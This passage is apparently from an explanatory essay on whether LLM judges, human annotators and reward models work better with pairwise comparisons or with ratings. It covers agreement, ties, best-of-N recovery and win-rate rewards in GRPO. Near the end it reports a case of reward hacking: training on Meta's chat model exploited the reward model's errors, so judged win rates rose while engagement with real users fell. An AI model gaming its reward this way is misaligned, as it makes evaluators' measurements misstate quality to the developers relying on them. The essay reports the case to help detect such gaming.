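Experts also seem to agree more when they compare items than when they rate them. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts rate 150 Chinese paintings from 1 to 5 and compare them in pairs on five qualities, such as composition and brush technique. Kendall's W, which measures agreement from 0 (none) to 1 (identical rankings), was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. For each quality, each expert compared a painting about 24 times but rated it only once, which favors comparisons. However, the researchers report that comparisons still produced more agreement when they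 equalized the number of judgments.

The best objection is that agreement can come from a shared bias. Suppose A is better than B by 0.5, but B's confident tone adds 1 to its apparent quality for every annotator. If the noise in the apparent gap has a standard deviation of 2, 60% of annotators choose B, and two annotators agree 52% of the time. If a better format cuts that standard deviation to 0.5, 84% choose B, and two annotators agree 73% of the time. Agreement rises, but the share of correct choices falls from 40% to 16%.

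Shah and colleagues' experiments partly answer this, because comparing produced fewer errors than scoring in all five tasks that had correct answers. But writing style can't bias judgments in a task like estimating the size of a circle. With chatbot responses, Tripathi and colleagues found that style swayed LLM judges more when they compared than when they scored, so comparisons could easily be both less noisy and more biased.

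Human agreement about chatbot responses is also less impressive than the experts' agreement about paintings. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025), three to five annotators compared most pairs of responses, each recording which response was better and by how much. Their agreement was 0.489 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.878 after the researchers discarded outlying votes and disputed pairs. Agreement on helpfulness ratings in the companion dataset was 0.791, which is lower than for the filtered comparisons, but the filtering may explain the difference.

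### Telling close responses apart

Another argument for comparisons is that LLM judges often give two responses the same score even when one is better, so the scores don't show which to choose. If the same judges usually pick the better response when they see both, a developer who needs a choice should ask for a comparison.

*PersEvalBench* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) tested whether LLM judges notice when a chatbot misuses what it knows about a user. In one conversation, the user first insists on an online-only degree, then says a hybrid one would be fine. A good response recommends hybrid programs, and a bad one still rules them out. The benchmark has 403 pairs, each with one good response and one with a deliberate error.

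Five judges rated every response separately from 1 to 5 and also compared each pair in both orders. The good response got the higher rating in 63.0% of pairs and tied in 35.9%. When comparing the responses directly, the judges picked the good one 89.0% of the time.

The 26-point gap exaggerates the advantage of comparison, because most of the ratings' failures are ties. The ratings put the bad response ahead in only about 1% of pairs, while comparison picks it in 11%. Breaking every tie with a coin flip would bring the ratings' accuracy to 81%, still eight points below comparison.

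Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues warn that a judge that compares responses accurately may not be able to assess one alone. The two responses in a pair differ mainly in how they use the user's history, so seeing both shows the judge what to check. That contrast helps a developer choose between two drafts, but it isn't available when deciding whether to send the only draft. When judges had to say whether a single response used too little of the user's information, too much, or the right amount, the four with published results caught between 32.0% and 66.5% of the errors.

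*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) found a similar problem with ties in best-of-N sampling. GPT-5 scored four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with reference scores, which many developers would accept. But 81% of the variation in the reference scores was between prompts, and much of the correlation reflected which prompts had good responses in general. Within a prompt, the correlation was only 0.27.

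Landesberg measures success by recovery, which is 0% if the judge does no better than picking at random and 100% if it always picks the best response. GPT-5 achieved 21.0% as the judge. It used only about 20 of the possible scores, and it gave two responses to the same prompt the same score 66.5% of the time.

In a test on 7,000 pairs, asking GPT-5 to compare responses directly, rather than score each one separately, cut ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%. Among pairs where the separate scores tied but the reference scores didn't, GPT-5 nearly always named a winner when comparing directly and was right 78.5% of the time.

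The improvement disappeared when Landesberg had judges compare every pair among four responses.

| Judge | Prompts | Recovery, separate scores | Recovery, all pairs | Tokens used for all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% | 2.4 times as many |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% | 2.1 times as many |

These samples are small, and GPT-5's separate scores recovered 79.8% here but only 21.0% in the main experiment, so the figures depend on the setup. Still, they show that a judge that does well with two responses may not do well with four.

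Comparing responses does more than get rid of ties. In a separate test on 500 prompts, Landesberg scored every response five times and averaged the results. The share of prompts with a tie for first place fell from 99% to 29%, but accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%. The direct comparisons seem to have drawn out information that repeated scoring didn't.

The argument from ties barely applies to scalar reward models, because they output decimals and almost never tie. It also depends on ties being mistakes. *PersEvalBench* was designed so that they are, but some responses are equally good, and an evaluator that always picks a winner will then reward something irrelevant. In HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, so the ratings missed a real preference in those pairs, but a tie was about right in the other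 54.5%.

### People who use scales differently

Comparisons also require weaker assumptions about annotators. Suppose two annotators both prefer A to B. A strict one would give them 3 and 2 out of 5, and a generous one would give them 5 and 4. If the strict annotator rates A and the generous one rates B, B gets the higher score even though both prefer A. Asking either annotator to compare the two responses avoids this problem. Using a simpler rating scale doesn't, because even a thumbs-up can mean different things to different people, as Goldberger and Rudi (2026) point out in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*.

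Developers can sometimes correct ratings for this, a step that comparisons don't need. If each annotator has rated many similar responses, subtracting each annotator's average from their own ratings puts A back ahead. But if one annotator got mostly good responses and the other mostly bad ones, the correction would remove a real difference in quality.

A more serious objection is that training on pooled comparisons reintroduces a common scale. Annotators don't have to say how strong their preferences are, but Bradley–Terry scores treat all preferences as equally strong, and counting one vote per person is a way of weighing one person's interests against another's. This equal weighting is why the scores favored leaving Pell Grants out of the college advice.

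A developer could fairly reply that a pairwise preference model needs no such scale to predict what share of people will choose each response. But once training makes the language model write whatever wins more often, those people's votes determine what everyone gets. As the earlier sections showed, pooled votes can also form cycles, and comparisons within prompts can't reveal which prompts matter most.

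Comparisons let annotators avoid assumptions about a common scale, but the developer still has to make those assumptions when combining the votes. This is some improvement, since one person can openly choose how to weigh the votes instead of leaving the weighting to each annotator's habits.

### Win rates as rewards

To train on comparisons, developers have to turn them into a number for each response. A simple way is to use each response's win rate against the others in its group as the reward in GRPO. A baseline in *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) does this for long, open-ended writing.

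*ArenaRL* (2026) uses tournaments to rank attempts by agents, which are language models that use tools over many steps. Its judge compares two complete attempts, including the reasoning, tool calls and tool outputs, and gives each a score based on that comparison.

Win rates protect training from a judge whose scores drift or bunch together, but they also discard how much better one response is than another. If four responses have a clear order, their win rates are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. GRPO's standardization always turns these into 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, whether the responses differ enormously or hardly at all. GOPO deliberately assigns evenly spaced rewards like these.

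The average win rate within a group is always 50%, so it can't show whether the language model is improving. To measure progress, a developer has to compare new responses with a fixed set, such as responses from an earlier version of the model.

The other drawback of comparisons is the number of evaluations they require. Comparing every pair among eight responses in both orders takes 56 evaluations, whereas a knockout tournament takes only 14. But the tournament leaves the four first-round losers unranked, and a single wrong verdict can eliminate the best response. If the best response wins each comparison 80% of the time, it wins all three rounds only 51% of the time. When every pair is compared, one wrong verdict lowers its win rate by only a seventh.

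The evidence is mixed on whether comparison-based rewards produce better language models. Replacing a scalar model with Jia and colleagues' system improved training, but the General Preference Model's advantage disappeared once the benchmark corrected for response length.

### Combining ratings and comparisons

HelpSteer2-Preference tests most directly whether developers should train on ratings or comparisons. Earlier studies used different prompts and responses for each format. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues asked annotators to rate both responses in a pair and then compare them. They trained all their reward models from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Their regression model learned to predict the helpfulness rating of a single response.

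| Reward model | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0% |
| Bradley–Terry, ignoring strength of preference | 91.5% |
| Bradley–Terry, weighted by strength | 92.7% |
| Regression first, then weighted Bradley–Terry | 93.7% |
| The same combined model, with its weights extrapolated | 94.1% |
| Best model that reads both responses and writes which is better | 90.0% |

The weighted version multiplies the loss on a pair by 1, 2 or 3, depending on whether the winner was slightly better, better or much better. It scored 0.3 points below regression, a difference too small to matter on a benchmark of 2,985 tasks. The researchers conclude that the format makes little difference as long as training uses everything the annotators recorded. Recording how much better the winner was seems to have improved the models' scores on RewardBench, even though the benchmark tests only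 whether a model can pick the better response.

Training on ratings first and comparisons second worked better than training on either alone. The researchers got a final gain by moving the reward model's weights further in the direction they had changed during the second stage. Reinforcement learning with this reward model raised Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's score on Arena-Hard from 55.7% to 85.0%.

The model that read both responses did worst, but this is weak evidence against pairwise models in general, because that model had to output its judgment as text and was trained on only about 6,800 pairs. A pairwise model that outputs a probability might do better.

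These results are from 2024, when the combined model led RewardBench. Researchers have since introduced RewardBench 2. NVIDIA, which ran the study, has since combined elements of both approaches in the Nemotron-Cascade 2 judge, which scores two responses side by side.

Nie and colleagues combine the two kinds of model by training on a scalar model's scores and adding a pairwise model as a second check. Adding a pairwise model doesn't remove the need to test on different prompts and with real users. Such tests exposed a problem with version 12 of Meta's chat model. Its win rate according to the reward models jumped to 70.7% on prompts from users but fell to 43.7% on prompts from internal testing, a gap that suggested a problem. When Meta tried the model on real users for a week, engagement fell by 2.9%. The researchers concluded that training had exploited the reward model's mistakes, and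 they now aim for a win rate of about 60% and treat anything above 65% as a warning.

Ratings can also give comparisons a fixed scale. Zhao and colleagues estimated each painting's quality $q$ from comparisons, then converted it to a score between 1 and 5:

$$\hat s=1+4\,\sigma(aq+b)$$

They chose $a$ and $b$ to match the ratings of paintings that the experts had rated alike. These anchors also influenced the estimates of $q$. With the anchors, two ways of estimating quality gave scores that differed by 0.157 on average, compared with 0.282 without them. The smaller difference shows only that the scores are stable, because sharing anchors would bring the two methods closer whether or not the scores were right.

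Zhao and colleagues also used comparisons to train a model that can then score a painting on its own, without further comparisons. A language model that can read images compared every pair among 50 paintings, then compared each remaining painting with 10 of those 50. This took about 31,000 comparisons, whereas comparing every possible pair would have taken 4.5 million. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for scoring the paintings in the order that the comparisons implied. The correlation between its scores and the experts' combined scores rose from 0.504 to 0.709. When the model was trained on its own ratings instead, the correlation reached only 0.557.

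To find the best few items in a large pool, Goldberger and Rudi's method tends to use thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings early and comparisons later. For example, someone could rate 16 responses, keep four and compare all six pairs among those. That takes 22 judgments, while comparing every pair among the 16 would take 120. In simulations, their method beat the few existing alternatives. It assumes that every item has one fixed quality, so it too uses comparisons to estimate a score.

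Goldberger and Rudi say that ratings can be cheaper than comparisons, whereas Shah and colleagues found that scoring took longer. Both can be right, because the time scoring takes depends on the task. Giving a thumbs-up is much quicker than estimating the distance between two cities.

### What each use needs

Whether comparisons are enough depends on what the developer will do with the verdicts.

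| Use | What the evaluator has to supply | Are comparisons within one prompt enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Return the best of N responses | The best response | Yes |
| Train on the best response to each prompt | The best response | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning on ranks or win rates | The order of the responses | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning on raw scores | The gaps between responses | Only if vote shares are the right measure of the gaps |
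| Accept worse answers to some prompts for better answers to others | Gaps on a scale that all prompts share | No |
| Reject every response below a threshold | A fixed level of quality | No |
| Find which of two language models wins more often | A winner for each prompt | Yes |

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues recommend regression models for filtering training data because these models' scores have a set meaning, from 0 for not helpful to 4 for perfectly helpful. Their best Bradley–Terry model's scores ranged from −33.50 to 2.65 on RewardBench and can be interpreted only by comparing them with the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

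Developers don't always respect this limit. In rejection sampling, Nie and colleagues add the best response to a prompt to their training data only if its score reaches a preset threshold. The same threshold could be strict for one prompt and lenient for another. The team also selects data with models that predict whether a user will continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up. Those predictions are probabilities, so a threshold on them has a clear meaning.

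Putting scores on a meaningful scale doesn't help an evaluator choose between responses. Landesberg rescaled the scores of five judges to match the reference scores without changing their order. The overall correlation rose by about 23% on average, but recovery fell by only 0.3 percentage points.
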